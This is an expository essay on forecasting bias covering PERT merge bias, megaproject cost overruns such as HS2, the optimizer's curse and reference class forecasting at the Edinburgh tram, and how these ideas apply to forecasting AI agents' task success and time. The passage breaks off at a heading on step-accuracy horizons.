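The best-known study of PERT's errors is MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, which first appeared as a RAND Corporation memorandum in 1962. Van Slyke credits the study and an argument of his own with establishing that PERT's expected finish is always optimistic. According to Sullivan and Hayya (1978), *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, the study found errors of up to 33% in the expected time and 17% in the standard deviation in extreme cases, and below 5% or 10% in realistic ones.

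These percentages probably describe errors in single steps, not merge bias, because they match the largest errors PERT's two formulas can make for one step. If the most likely time equals the optimistic time, the formula puts the average a sixth of the way along the range from a to b. The true average could be as late as halfway, a gap of a third of the range. PERT always sets the standard deviation at a sixth of the range, but the true value could be close to zero, an error of about 17% of the range.

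Merge bias has no such ceiling. Sullivan and Hayya also cite an example from Hartley and Wortham (1966), *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis*, in which PERT's expected finish was 172% too optimistic. Presumably the true figure was 2.7 times the forecast, since a duration can't be 172% below its true value. Klingel (1966), in *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network*, describes an actual project in which the manager's chances of finishing on time looked very good but were very poor. Such cases arise when many parallel paths have similar average durations and large variances. A project with one dominant path has almost no merge bias, so no single percentage applies to all PERT schedules.

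Van Slyke's remedy was Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random duration for every step, finds the longest path, records its length and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the recorded lengths is an unbiased estimate of the finishing time, because each length is set by whichever branch finishes last in that draw. The share of draws that finish by a given date estimates the chance of meeting it. On an IBM 7090, 10,000 draws for a network of 200 steps would have taken about 20 minutes with one common type of distribution.

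For one small network from an Air Force handbook, PERT gave an expected finish of 66.0 and simulation gave 67.0, a difference of 1.5%. When Van Slyke kept the same optimistic and pessimistic times but made every duration between them equally likely, the two figures were 72 and 77.6, because the wider spread caused a path other than the critical one to finish last more often.

Simulation also shows which steps deserve a manager's attention. Van Slyke calculated a "criticality index" for each step, the share of draws in which it lies on the longest path. In one example, the step with the highest index, 0.72, was not on PERT's critical path, so a manager who watched only that path would have neglected the step most likely to delay the project.

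Simulation does not correct optimistic inputs. Van Slyke called the problems of collecting data "just as grievous" for simulation as for PERT, since simulation also needs the shape of each distribution. In PERT, the pessimistic time is supposed to be one that only about one step in a hundred would need, but fewer than half of the students in Buehler's thesis study finished by their worst-case date. If engineers' pessimistic times are anything like the students', simulation will remove the merge bias but still give a date that is much too early.

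PERT is still used despite these criticisms. The Project Management Institute's *Project schedule risk analysis* advises managers against using it for risk analysis on any schedule with more than one path, which means almost every real schedule. Yet almost all project management courses teach it and project software includes it, according to Goman and Pecerska's *Merge Event Bias in Project Evaluation Techniques*.

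### Whether PERT steered Polaris

Much of PERT's reputation came from the success of Polaris. PMI's *They wrote the book*, a history of project management literature, traces the claim that PERT saved a year to Vice Admiral Raborn, head of the Special Projects Office, who made it in a 1959 article.

The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky (1972) argued instead, in *The Polaris System Development*, that PERT was as much a way to protect the programme from outside interference as a management tool. In a later summary, he said more bluntly that PERT had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success, and that the office cultivated the myth that it did because outsiders' belief in the system won the office funds and priority and kept auditors away. Laufer and Jeffrey (2014) quote Davies and Hobday, who agree that PERT "was not actually used to build the system" and credit leadership,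 good management and shared commitment instead.

Sapolsky's account is more credible than Raborn's claim, because Raborn's office benefited from PERT's fame. If Sapolsky is right, the success of Polaris is no evidence that PERT's dates were accurate or that its merge bias was harmless, because the people building the missile did not rely on those dates.

### Parallel sub-agents

An AI agent can also divide a job among sub-agents that work at the same time, and then combine their results. Suppose ten sub-agents each need 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and forecast this correctly. If their times are independent and normally distributed, a lead agent that promises the combined result in 10 minutes will wait about 13 minutes on average for the slowest sub-agent. This figure follows from the arithmetic above and is not a measurement.

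Occasional long delays make this worse. If a sub-agent usually takes 9 minutes but gets stuck one time in ten and takes 19, its average is still 10 minutes. With ten independent sub-agents, the chance that at least one gets stuck is 65%, and the average wait for all ten is 15.5 minutes. Sub-agents that run on the same model and use the same websites will probably tend to get stuck together, which reduces the bias. A developer can't tell how often that happens from records of single sub-agents, and would need records of whole jobs to correct the lead agent's forecast.

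The bias reverses if the sub-agents all attempt the same piece of work and the lead agent needs only one result. PERT's designers also mentioned this case, in which a project might pursue alternatives in parallel and abandon the rest once one was complete. With two of the 10-minute sub-agents, the faster one finishes in 8.9 minutes on average, so a forecast of 10 is too pessimistic. This assumes that the first result is correct. If the lead agent has to check it and sometimes wait for the second, some or all of the time saved is lost.

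## Megaproject cost overruns: the record and the dispute over causes

We can calculate PERT's bias from the project network alone, but a real budget can be wrong for many other reasons. Researchers who study large public works instead compare what finished projects cost with what their planners had budgeted. They agree that budgets are usually too low but disagree about why.

### Budgets and final costs

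Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion. After adjusting for inflation, they found that 86% of the projects cost more than the budget at the time of the decision to build. The number of projects of each type comes from Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, a trade journal's report on the dispute described below.

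| Type | Projects | Average overrun | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |
| All | 258 | 28% | 39 |

Overruns had not become smaller over the 70 years that the data cover.

The size of a cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate is used as the baseline. The Suez Canal cost 20 times its earliest estimate, but only three times the estimate from the year before construction began. Flyvbjerg and colleagues used the estimate at the time of the decision to build because they wanted to know whether politicians had good information when they approved a project. Someone who wants to judge the builders would use the contract price, which is set later and is usually closer to the final cost.

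This choice explains much of the apparent disagreement about how common overruns are. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found that only 34% of 542 Australian transport projects went over budget. But *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) points out that the institute measured overruns mainly from the award of contracts. The institute also excluded 56 projects with very large overruns. Among 51 projects it researched by hand, 65% went over budget, and the average overrun was 52%.

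Flyvbjerg's later database is much larger and goes beyond transport. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on more than 16,000 projects, from Olympic Games to solar farms. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. Among IT projects, 18% went more than 50% over budget, and their average overrun was 447%.

### Why an average overrun misleads a planner

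Suppose 100 IT projects have a budget of £1 million each. If 18 of them overrun by 447% on average and the other 82 come in exactly on budget, the total cost is about £180 million, an average overrun of 80%. A planner who adds 80% to a new project's budget will probably set aside far too much, but in the bad cases will still run out of money.

Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, meaning that extreme results are much more common than under a normal curve. If overruns followed a normal curve with the 2002 study's average of 28% and standard deviation of 39 percentage points, about one project in 200,000 would cost at least three times its budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues mention the Sydney Opera House, which cost about 15 times the projected amount, and Concorde, which cost 12 times.

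Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, describe IT overruns with a power law, a common model of fat tails. If C is a project's final cost as a multiple of its budget, a power law says that for large values of c

$$P(C > c) \propto c^{-\alpha}$$

A smaller α means a fatter tail. In an exact power law, the projects above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold. The book's IT projects that cost more than 1.5 times their budget averaged 5.47 times their budget, which would make α about 1.4. In that case, 38% of the projects that reach any given multiple of their budget also reach twice that multiple. This is only a rough fit to two published figures, but it shows why standard deviations are a poor guide here. When α is below 2, the theoretical variance is infinite, so a sample's standard deviation depends mostly on its few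 worst projects.

### Costs that add and costs that trigger others

A total overrun does not show how it arose. If every budget line is too low by the same proportion, as in the crane example, the percentage overrun does not grow with the length of the project.

Delays can work differently. A project pays for staff, sites and equipment every month, and if one contractor finishes late, the next may have to wait and demand compensation. Suppose that each pound of extra cost leads to another r pounds of extra cost, which leads to more in turn. An initial overrun of x then grows to

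$$x + rx + r^2x + \dots = \frac{x}{1-r}$$

An initial overrun of 10% becomes 12.5% if r is 0.2, 20% if r is 0.5, and 100% if r is 0.9. This could be one source of the fat tail, since a few projects in which problems spread easily would have very large overruns. But a project with a single huge mistake in its first estimate would look the same in a table of final costs.

Evidence on duration is more informative. *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (2004), a follow-up study by Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, found that each additional year between the decision to build and completion was associated with about 4.6 more percentage points of overrun. At that fixed yearly amount, ten more years would add 46 points. Compounding at 4.6% a year would add 57%, a small difference given how widely overruns vary. The link could also arise because projects that run short of money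 often slow down, or because difficult projects tend to be both slow and expensive.

Most cost growth in Swedish transport projects seems to occur during planning. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, tracked projects from early planning to completion. Estimates rose considerably during planning, but those at the final decision stage were close to the final cost on average. Construction delays therefore cannot explain most of the average increase, although they may have caused large overruns on individual projects.

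### High Speed 2

High Speed 2 (HS2), a railway under construction between London and Birmingham, is among the most expensive current examples. The British government's business case of April 2020 allowed up to £44.6 billion for the line, in 2019 prices. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, reported in *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) that the programme could now cost up to £102.7 billion. That is 2.3 times the 2020 limit. Completion is due between 2040 and 2043, 3 to 13 years later than previous estimates.

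The committee gives no price year for its figure, and some of the increase is probably inflation. If prices rose by 30% between the two estimates, the real overrun would be about 77% instead of 130%.

Changes of scope complicate the comparison further. HS2 was originally meant to continue to Manchester and Leeds, and the £46.8 billion spent by March 2026 includes money for the cancelled northern leg. Andy Burnham's government now plans to restore the link from Birmingham to Manchester, according to *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (Vickers, 2026). If it does, the total will rise because the railway will be longer, and we should not count the cost of the extra track as an error in the 2020 estimate.

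We can make a rough guess at the direct cost of delay. At the top of the committee's range, £55.9 billion remains to be spent over 14 to 17 years, or £3.3 billion to £4.0 billion a year. If a tenth of that annual spending pays for offices, management and idle sites, which cost money however little gets built, a ten-year delay would add £3 billion to £4 billion. This is a small part of the £58 billion difference between the two headline figures. The rest would have to come from inflation, low original estimates, design changes, or the indirect effects of delay, such as contractors' claims and rework.

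Improper charges by contractors also seem to explain little. Construction Enquirer's *HS2 reset hinges on contractor deals and £8bn Euston plan* (2026) reports that a review identified £500 million of contractor costs that HS2 might refuse to pay, about 1% of what it had spent. Contract terms may matter more. Construction Enquirer's *HS2 renegotiates contracts with construction giants* (2026) reports that two groups of contractors agreed in July 2026 to new terms that leave taxpayers with less of the risk. Under the old terms, the contractors presumably had less to lose when costs rose.

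The National Audit Office warned that running slower trains, one of the latest attempts to save money on HS2, might save less than ministers hope, according to Civil Service World's *DfT still faces ‘high level of uncertainty’ over HS2 costs, watchdog warns* (2026). HS2's cost totals mix increases that were built in from the start with those that later problems triggered. An auditor would need to trace each increase to its cause and date to find out how far the costs have compounded.

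### Optimism and deception

There are at least four explanations for low budgets. One is that planners sincerely expect projects to go better than they do, as in the planning fallacy. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl rejected this as the main cause in 2002. They argued that professional forecasters would have noticed and corrected their mistakes over 70 years, and that honest errors would fall about equally above and below the true cost.

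They favoured a second explanation, strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to get a project approved. American cities compete for a limited pool of federal transport money, so a city that estimates honestly may lose to one that understates its costs. Promoters can also leave out safety features or geological risks at first and add them after construction begins, a practice known as "salami tactics".

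Some planners have admitted to skewing forecasts deliberately. Martin Wachs interviewed people involved in American transit projects, and in case after case they told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. A planner in a later study told interviewers, "You will often as a planner know the real costs." These confessions prove that deception happens, but they come from a small number of cases and cannot show how much of the average overrun it causes.

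Buehler's students knew that they usually finished close to their deadlines and still predicted that they would finish the next task days early, which weakens the argument that professionals would have learned from experience. By 2018, Flyvbjerg and colleagues had given optimism a much larger role, calling human bias, "psychological and political", the root cause of overruns and treating delusion and deception as complementary.

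Sincere optimism and cynical promotion are often hard to tell apart because both can produce the same forecast. The 1987 prospectus for the Channel Tunnel gave investors 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs, and the tunnel cost about twice its forecast. The World Bank calls this kind of budgeting the "EGAP-principle", for "everything goes according to plan".

### Choosing the cheapest estimate

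A third explanation requires no bias in the estimates. Suppose a government can build one of three railways, each of which would cost £100 million. Its engineers estimate each cost honestly, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of £20 million. The government builds the one with the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate is £83 million, so these projects cost about 20% more than their budgets. The chosen project avoids an overrun only if all three estimates are above £100 million, which happens one time in eight, so 87.5% of projects chosen this way overrun, close to the 86% in the 2002 study. With a standard deviation of £26 million, the overrun would be 28%, the same as the study's average.

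In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and analyzed it for decisions in general. It is the counterpart of merge bias, which arises when a project has to wait for the last of several branches. In their example, a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value out of three, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one is worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) published new figures for options that differ in true value, because a mistake in their original simulation had understated the effect.

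| Gap between neighbouring options | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the best option is far better than the others, a lucky error is less likely to determine the choice. This also applies to any planner, human or AI, that scores many plans and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods before choosing. In the simplest version, both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, and the planner moves each estimate y towards the average μ of comparable options:

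$$\text{adjusted estimate} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(y-\mu)$$

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. If comparable railways cost £100 million on average and both standard deviations are £20 million, an estimate of £80 million becomes £90 million. With this adjustment, the chosen project will no longer cost more than estimated on average, provided the planner has the right average and standard deviations. Using the wrong average would replace the original bias with a different one.

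Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, applied the idea to transport. They took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in Sweden's investment plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added unbiased random errors and chose the 100 projects with the highest estimated benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects overran by about 15% on average, and with errors of 50% they overran by about 30%. Overruns were larger when competition was tougher. When they enlarged the pool and chose only one project in ten, with errors of 40%, the average overrun was almost 40%.

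A minister who responds to overruns by demanding a higher benefit-cost ratio will therefore make the average overrun larger, because projects then need larger errors in their favor to pass. However, choosing projects by estimated ratio still gave much better projects than choosing at random, so selection bias is no reason to abandon cost-benefit analysis.

The simulations refute the claim that honest errors must balance out among the projects that get built. They do not show that planners are honest. Eliasson and Fosgerau acknowledge substantial evidence of deliberate deception and claim only that overruns alone cannot prove it. The size of the selection effect depends on how much estimated costs influence approval. Studies disagree about whether benefit-cost ratios influence approval, but Eliasson and Fosgerau reasonably assume that cost nearly always matters when money is scarce.

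### Scope changes and the quarrel of 2018

The fourth explanation is that projects change after planners estimate their cost. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui defend this explanation in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), their attack on the 2002 study. They divide researchers into "evolutionists", who attribute overruns to changes in scope and definition between the first plan and completion, and "psycho-strategists", who attribute them to deception and unjustified optimism. They accept that optimism and deception influence some budgets, but see no evidence that these are the main causes of overruns. In their view, asking whether an estimate is an error or a lie leaves out most of what happens in a complicated project.

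They also object to the data. Forster quotes their complaint that a sample of 258 projects is unrepresentative and that comparing projects from 1928 and 1995 makes little sense because technology, laws and safety standards have changed so much. They add that governments decide to build at different stages of design, so the baselines are not comparable.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that scope changes do raise costs, but argued that the changes themselves result from biased planning. Biased planners underestimate how much a project will have to include, and adding the missing parts during construction causes the overrun. They had already said in 2002 that the sample was probably unrepresentative, but they think the real record is worse, because managers of bad projects have a reason to withhold their data. In a further exchange in 2019, Flyvbjerg and colleagues complained in *On de-bunking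 “Fake News” in the post-truth era* that their critics had quietly corrected one of 14 alleged statistical errors and ignored the other 13.

Flyvbjerg's side is right about sample size. The number of projects a study needs depends very little on how many exist, and an average overrun of 28% in 258 projects is far too large to be chance. Other data also show overruns, including an earlier study by Love and others, in which 55 of 58 Australian projects exceeded their contract price. But an unrepresentative sample doesn't give a precise average for all projects, however large it is, and the argument that the missing projects did worse is plausible but unproven.

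Their position on causes is harder to test, because if a planner's failure to foresee a change always counts as bias, no scope change could be evidence against them. The Los Angeles Blue Line, a light-rail project, gained safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences after its first budget. The original estimate was misleading if promoters had left these out to make the line look cheap. But the city may instead have decided later that it wanted a better railway, in which case the extra money bought something that nobody had promised for the original price. In their 2018 reply, they also repeat the argument that honest errors would be close to random, which Eliasson and Fosgerau had already shown to be wrong when projects are chosen on the basis of their estimates.

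### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A project's final cost is consistent with all four explanations, so researchers need other records to distinguish between them. The table shows what we would expect if each explanation alone accounted for the overrun.

| Explanation | Planners' private estimates | Projects approved without competition | Cost of the original design |
|---|---|---|---|
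| Optimistic bias | Too low | Still overrun | Over budget |
| Deliberate understatement | About right | Little or no overrun | Over budget |
| Selection | About right across all candidates, too low for the winners | No overrun on average | Over budget |
| Scope change | About right for the original design | Still overrun | About on budget |

Planners' private estimates would be the best evidence of deception, but planners have good reason to withhold them. Scope change would be easier to check, because auditors could use a finished project's accounts to separate the cost of the original design from that of later additions. They would still have to judge which additions a competent planner should have included from the start.

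Selection is hard to test directly because nobody learns what a rejected project would have cost. Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest checking whether the projects that turned out worst also had the most flattering forecasts, as their model predicts under certain assumptions. But deception could easily produce the same pattern, since a promoter has to exaggerate more to win approval for a bad project.

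Projects that did not have to compete for money are more useful evidence. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl note that American states receive most federal highway money by formula, so road planners have less reason to understate costs than rail planners. Overruns were 20% for roads and 45% for rail. That fits both deception and selection, but rail costs may also be harder to estimate. A better test would compare similar roads that did and did not have to compete for money.

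In the Swedish record, the average estimate was about right by the final decision, whereas incurably optimistic planners would still have set their budgets too low. Detailed design work may have corrected earlier optimism, or much of the earlier shortfall may have come from competition for a place in the plan, whether the low estimates were honest errors or deliberate. Scope may also have grown during planning, in which case the final estimate would already include the growth.

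## The Edinburgh tram: correcting a whole plan from past projects

A planner can set a realistic budget without knowing what causes overruns, though preventing them requires knowing the causes. If similar railways have typically cost 40% more than budgeted, the planner can add 40% to the next railway's budget, whatever mixture of optimism, deception, selection and changes of scope produced the earlier overruns. Reference class forecasting turns this outside view into a formal procedure.

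### From past overruns to a budget

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes the method in three steps. The planner starts by choosing a reference class, a group of finished projects that resemble the new one. It has to be large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. The planner then works out how far each project overran its estimate at the decision to build, after removing inflation, and ranks the overruns from smallest to largest. Finally, the funder decides how much risk of an overrun to accept, and the planner reads the matching uplift off the ranking:

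$$\text{budget} = \text{estimate} \times (1 + u_q)$$

Here u_q is the overrun that a share q of past projects did not exceed. A funder who accepts a 20% risk of an overrun sets q at 0.8.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi calculated such uplifts for Britain's Department for Transport, which published them in 2004.

| Class | Past projects | Uplift for 50% certainty | Uplift for 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
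| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |

In October 2004, the engineering firm Arup used the rail uplifts in a review for the Scottish Parliament of Line 2 of Edinburgh's planned tram network. This was the first practical use that Flyvbjerg knew of. The line's promoter, a council-owned company called Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (tie), had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism bias, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the uplifts to the base cost and got £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. It thought even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for projects with a finished business case and Line 2 was at an earlier stage.

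The method corrects only the total. Arup did not re-estimate the cost of track, land or trams, and it thought the promoter had prepared its estimate rigorously. The extra £145 million in the higher figure is not assigned to any particular item. It covers whatever made earlier railways expensive, including problems that nobody listed and delays that spread from one contractor to the next, but it doesn't help a manager decide which items to watch.

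### How the promoter's allowance shrank

The promoter, tie, did not adopt the 2004 uplifts. Its 2005 draft business case relied on an older review and classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a category based on only three projects, all roads. That gave an uplift of 44%, which tie cut to 24% because it had made progress in managing risks. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21*, on risk and optimism bias, quotes tie's risk manager as saying that the allowance for a non-standard project "would just compromise the deliverability of the system". The available funding was then 54% above the base cost, and tie claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within it. Applying the 57% rail uplift would have shown that the money might well run out.

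By 2007 the plan was for a line from the airport to Newhaven. In the final business case, the estimated cost was £498 million, including a £49 million risk allowance, with 90% certainty that the allowance would be enough. The estimate included no uplift for optimism. The allowance came from a Monte Carlo simulation of risks that the project team had listed and rated, so any optimism in their ratings carried over into it. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, point out that the allowance was 15% of construction costs, whereas past rail projects implied that about 70% was needed for the same certainty.

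The promoter argued that its 90% figure was stricter than the official rule for that stage, which was the average simulated risk plus 6% of the total. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that, for the two phases then planned, the promoter had allowed £51.6 million, while the rule required £72.6 million. They also considered the 6% far too low, so following the rule would not have helped much.

### What the tram cost and what the Inquiry blamed

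The line opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and stopped at York Place in the city centre. The council reported a cost of £776.7 million. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 24* adds expenses charged to other budgets, such as street repairs and borrowing costs, for a best estimate of £835.7 million. The council had approved £545 million for the whole line to Newhaven.

The public inquiry, chaired by the judge Lord Hardie, reported in 2023. Its *Chapter 25* blames the failure to carry out a sensible plan. The promoter had intended to finish the design and move underground pipes and cables before construction began, so that a contractor could take on the remaining risk at a fixed price. But it signed the contract in May 2008 with both jobs unfinished. The contract listed the assumptions behind the price, and the contractor could claim more money if any of them proved false. The contract's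 cost rose from £239 million to £427 million, even though the contractor built a shorter line than planned. Moving the pipes and cables cost about £50 million more than planned, against a risk allowance of £8.5 million.

Lord Hardie called tie's failures "the principal cause", and the Scottish Government's *Edinburgh Tram Inquiry report Transport Secretary statement* repeats this verdict. The Inquiry also criticised the council, and faulted Scottish ministers for withdrawing their officials' oversight in 2007 while still paying most of the cost.

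These management failures also explain why the forecast was so poor. The promoter had justified its small allowance by saying that its contract plan would remove most of the risk. When it failed to carry out that plan, costs rose and it had set aside little money to cover them. An uplift based on other railways would not have depended on the plan working.

### Whether one overrun counts against the method

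We can't compare Arup's £400 million with the final cost, because the council built a different line. But we can apply the 2004 rail uplifts to the £449 million base cost in the 2007 business case.

| Certainty | Rail uplift | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | £629 million |
| 80% | 57% | £705 million |
| 90% | 68% | £754 million |
| 95% | 80% | £808 million |

The reported cost of £776.7 million is above the 80% figure, and the Inquiry's estimate is above even the 95% figure, although the line stopped short of its planned end. However, the uplifts exclude inflation, and the Inquiry counted some expenses that the records of other railways may leave out. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% in real terms, just below the 80% figure. But £776.7 million is also 52% more than the £512 million budgeted when the contracts were signed, so their calculation may not account for the missing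 section. Adding the £207.3 million that the council later budgeted for the extension to Newhaven to the Inquiry's estimate brings the full line to £1,043 million, which is probably above the 95% figure even after adjusting for inflation.

A result above the 80% figure would still be only weak evidence against the method, because one project in five should exceed that figure. Suppose a sceptic thinks that half of all projects do. An overrun is then 2.5 times as likely under the sceptic's view as under the method's, so seeing one should multiply the odds in the sceptic's favour by 2.5. The promoter gave itself only a 10% chance of exceeding its allowance, so the same overrun is twice as strong as evidence against its forecast. A proper test needs many projects. If ten independent projects had correct 80% figures, five or more would exceed them only about 3% of the time.

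The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry stressed that a funder also cannot tell from an 80% figure how large an overrun might be. For example, according to Oxford Global Project's *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project*, HS2 was funded with a 33% chance of an overrun. Its possible cost has since reached 2.3 times the limit set in 2020.

The same document describes Edinburgh's second use of the method, which the council commissioned for the tram extension to Newhaven and Flyvbjerg supervised. The consultants began with 152 light-rail projects and kept the 89 that extended existing lines, because these had overrun less than new ones. For a 50% certainty of staying within budget, they raised the base cost of £164 million by 17%, to £192 million. For 80% certainty, they raised it by 57%, to £258 million. The City of Edinburgh Council's *Trams to Newhaven project assurance* gives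 the approved budget as £207.3 million, which corresponded to 61% certainty.

The average overrun in this class was 32%, much higher than the 17% median, because a few projects had very large overruns. A funder with many projects should therefore add the average to each budget. Flyvbjerg advises that such a funder can use the 50% figure, which is the median, since savings on some projects will pay for overruns on others. But a government that built a hundred such extensions and added 17% to each would end up about 13% over budget in total.

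### Whether uplifts have improved accuracy

Britain, and then Denmark, made the method compulsory for government-funded transport projects. The 2018 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, described optimism-bias adjustments as a form of reference class forecasting and recommended that organisations use their own records where possible. The Inquiry complained in 2023 that the existing guidance relied on data almost two decades old, and asked for it to be revised at least every five years. The government has published *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, which contains new reference classes.

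Widespread use doesn't show that the method works. *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 critical review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, covers 61 articles. In most studies that applied uplifts to the records of finished projects, the forecasts improved. Bayram and Al-Jibouri did this for 420 public buildings in Turkey, and their estimates were closer to the final costs than the original ones. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that the method outperformed Monte Carlo simulation on construction work, but only when the reference projects were similar enough to the new one. The results were mixed for the dismantling of nine American nuclear plants.

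The evidence from practice is more limited and less favourable. Themsen followed a large Danish public project over several years and found that the method did not make its cost estimates more accurate. Park found more accurate forecasts in British projects that used the method than in American ones that used simulation, but the two countries differ in many other ways. In a study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank, Jenkins and colleagues found that uplifts would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones, with no overall gain. Fewer overruns after 2004 would not prove that forecasting had improved, because a larger budget is harder to exceed.

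A uniform uplift can remove the average bias and still leave the errors as large as before. Suppose two railways are each estimated at £100 million, and one ends up costing £100 million and the other £180 million. Adding 40% to both estimates makes the total right, but each forecast now misses by £40 million, which was also the average miss before the uplift. Similarly, when Buehler's students connected past deadlines to their new task, their predictions lost their average bias but had errors as large as before. Within a reference class, the method is well calibrated but can't tell good projects from bad ones, like the forecaster who gives every run a 0.6 chance of success.

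### Objections and replies

Cantarelli and colleagues question the theory behind the method. They argue that evidence that optimism causes overruns is mixed, that some estimators are too pessimistic, and that large projects use teams whose members may correct each other's estimates. Flyvbjerg replies that the method uses past outcomes, so it corrects for any human bias, deliberate or not. This is a good answer as long as new estimates err in the same way as old ones. But a promoter who expects a 40% uplift can submit an estimate 29% lower and end up with the original budget. Flyvbjerg proposes countering deliberate understatement with independent reviews and penalties for misleading forecasts.

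Choosing the reference class also takes judgement. In Edinburgh, the starting uplift could be 44% or 66%, depending on whether the tram counted as standard or non-standard engineering. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues recommend statistical tests to decide which projects belong together, but people still disagree. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry wanted the official classes to include one for light rail, whereas Flyvbjerg and Budzier had warned that a class of light rail alone would leave out useful data on similar railways.

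Even a well-chosen reference class may contain too few projects. Only about nine of the 46 rail projects from 2004 lie above the 80% mark. With a sample of that size, the true share of projects that stay within the mark could easily be anywhere from 68% to 92%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that 20 to 30 projects are enough to get started. That is probably enough to correct a typical budget, but too few to learn much about the worst cases. In a larger and more recent set of rail projects, they found a higher overrun at the 80% mark than in the 2004 set. New technologies may have no reference class. Nobody has yet built a fusion power plant, for example, so its planners have to use records from other complicated projects.

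Critics also worry that a larger budget will make projects more expensive. Flyvbjerg agrees, and told the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry that "if the money is there, it's going to be spent". He proposed making reserves difficult to draw on and writing contracts under which the builder shares in savings and overruns. Cantarelli and colleagues doubt that funders will accept uplifts as high as 68%. They fear a compromise of 20% or 30%, which might be too small to cover the risk but large enough to encourage waste.

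Forecasters can also bring judgement back in after the statistical work is done. Flyvbjerg told the Inquiry that planners should adjust an uplift only on the basis of data. Yet the consultants he supervised suggested that the Newhaven extension might be less risky than other projects in its reference class because of the precautions already taken, though they admitted that they could not quantify the effect.

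### The record an agent would need

A developer could correct an AI agent's forecasts in the same way, using a base rate instead of an uplift. If 36 of 100 comparable bookings succeeded, the forecast for the next one is 36%, even if multiplying the agent's confidence in each step gives 67%. The developer would need records of comparable completed tasks, including the failures, and a reliable way to check whether each one succeeded. To correct estimates of time or cost, the developer would also need the agent's original estimates.

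Developers can build such a record much faster than railway planners, because an agent can attempt many tasks in a day. But an agent may have no suitable record if its user asks for something unlike any earlier task, or if nobody has checked whether the earlier results were right. A record from an older model may also be a poor guide, because a new model can have a different success rate. Even with 46 comparable runs, as many as the rail projects of 2004, an estimated success rate of 36% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

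## Carrying out a known plan: how one error leads to others

A developer with no record of comparable whole tasks may still know how often an agent gets a single step right, and could use that to forecast how the plan will go. An experiment by Sinha and colleagues shows where such a forecast goes wrong. The experiment requires no planning from the model, so every failure is a failure to carry out steps that the model can already do.

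### A running sum

The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model is therefore given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary). If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

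Sinha and colleagues ran the task on Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any working. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. The share of runs without any error then fell quickly, dropping below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model, Qwen3-32B.

The models were almost perfect at looking up words and at adding pairs of numbers when they did each task separately. They made errors when they had to do both while carrying a total forward. The first turn hardly tests this, because the total starts at zero and the first answer is just the number in the dictionary. A developer who measured accuracy on that turn would have overestimated it for every later turn.

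### From step accuracy to horizon

The horizon H is the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Its formula follows from the product rule, with the same assumptions of a constant, independent step accuracy p and no repair:

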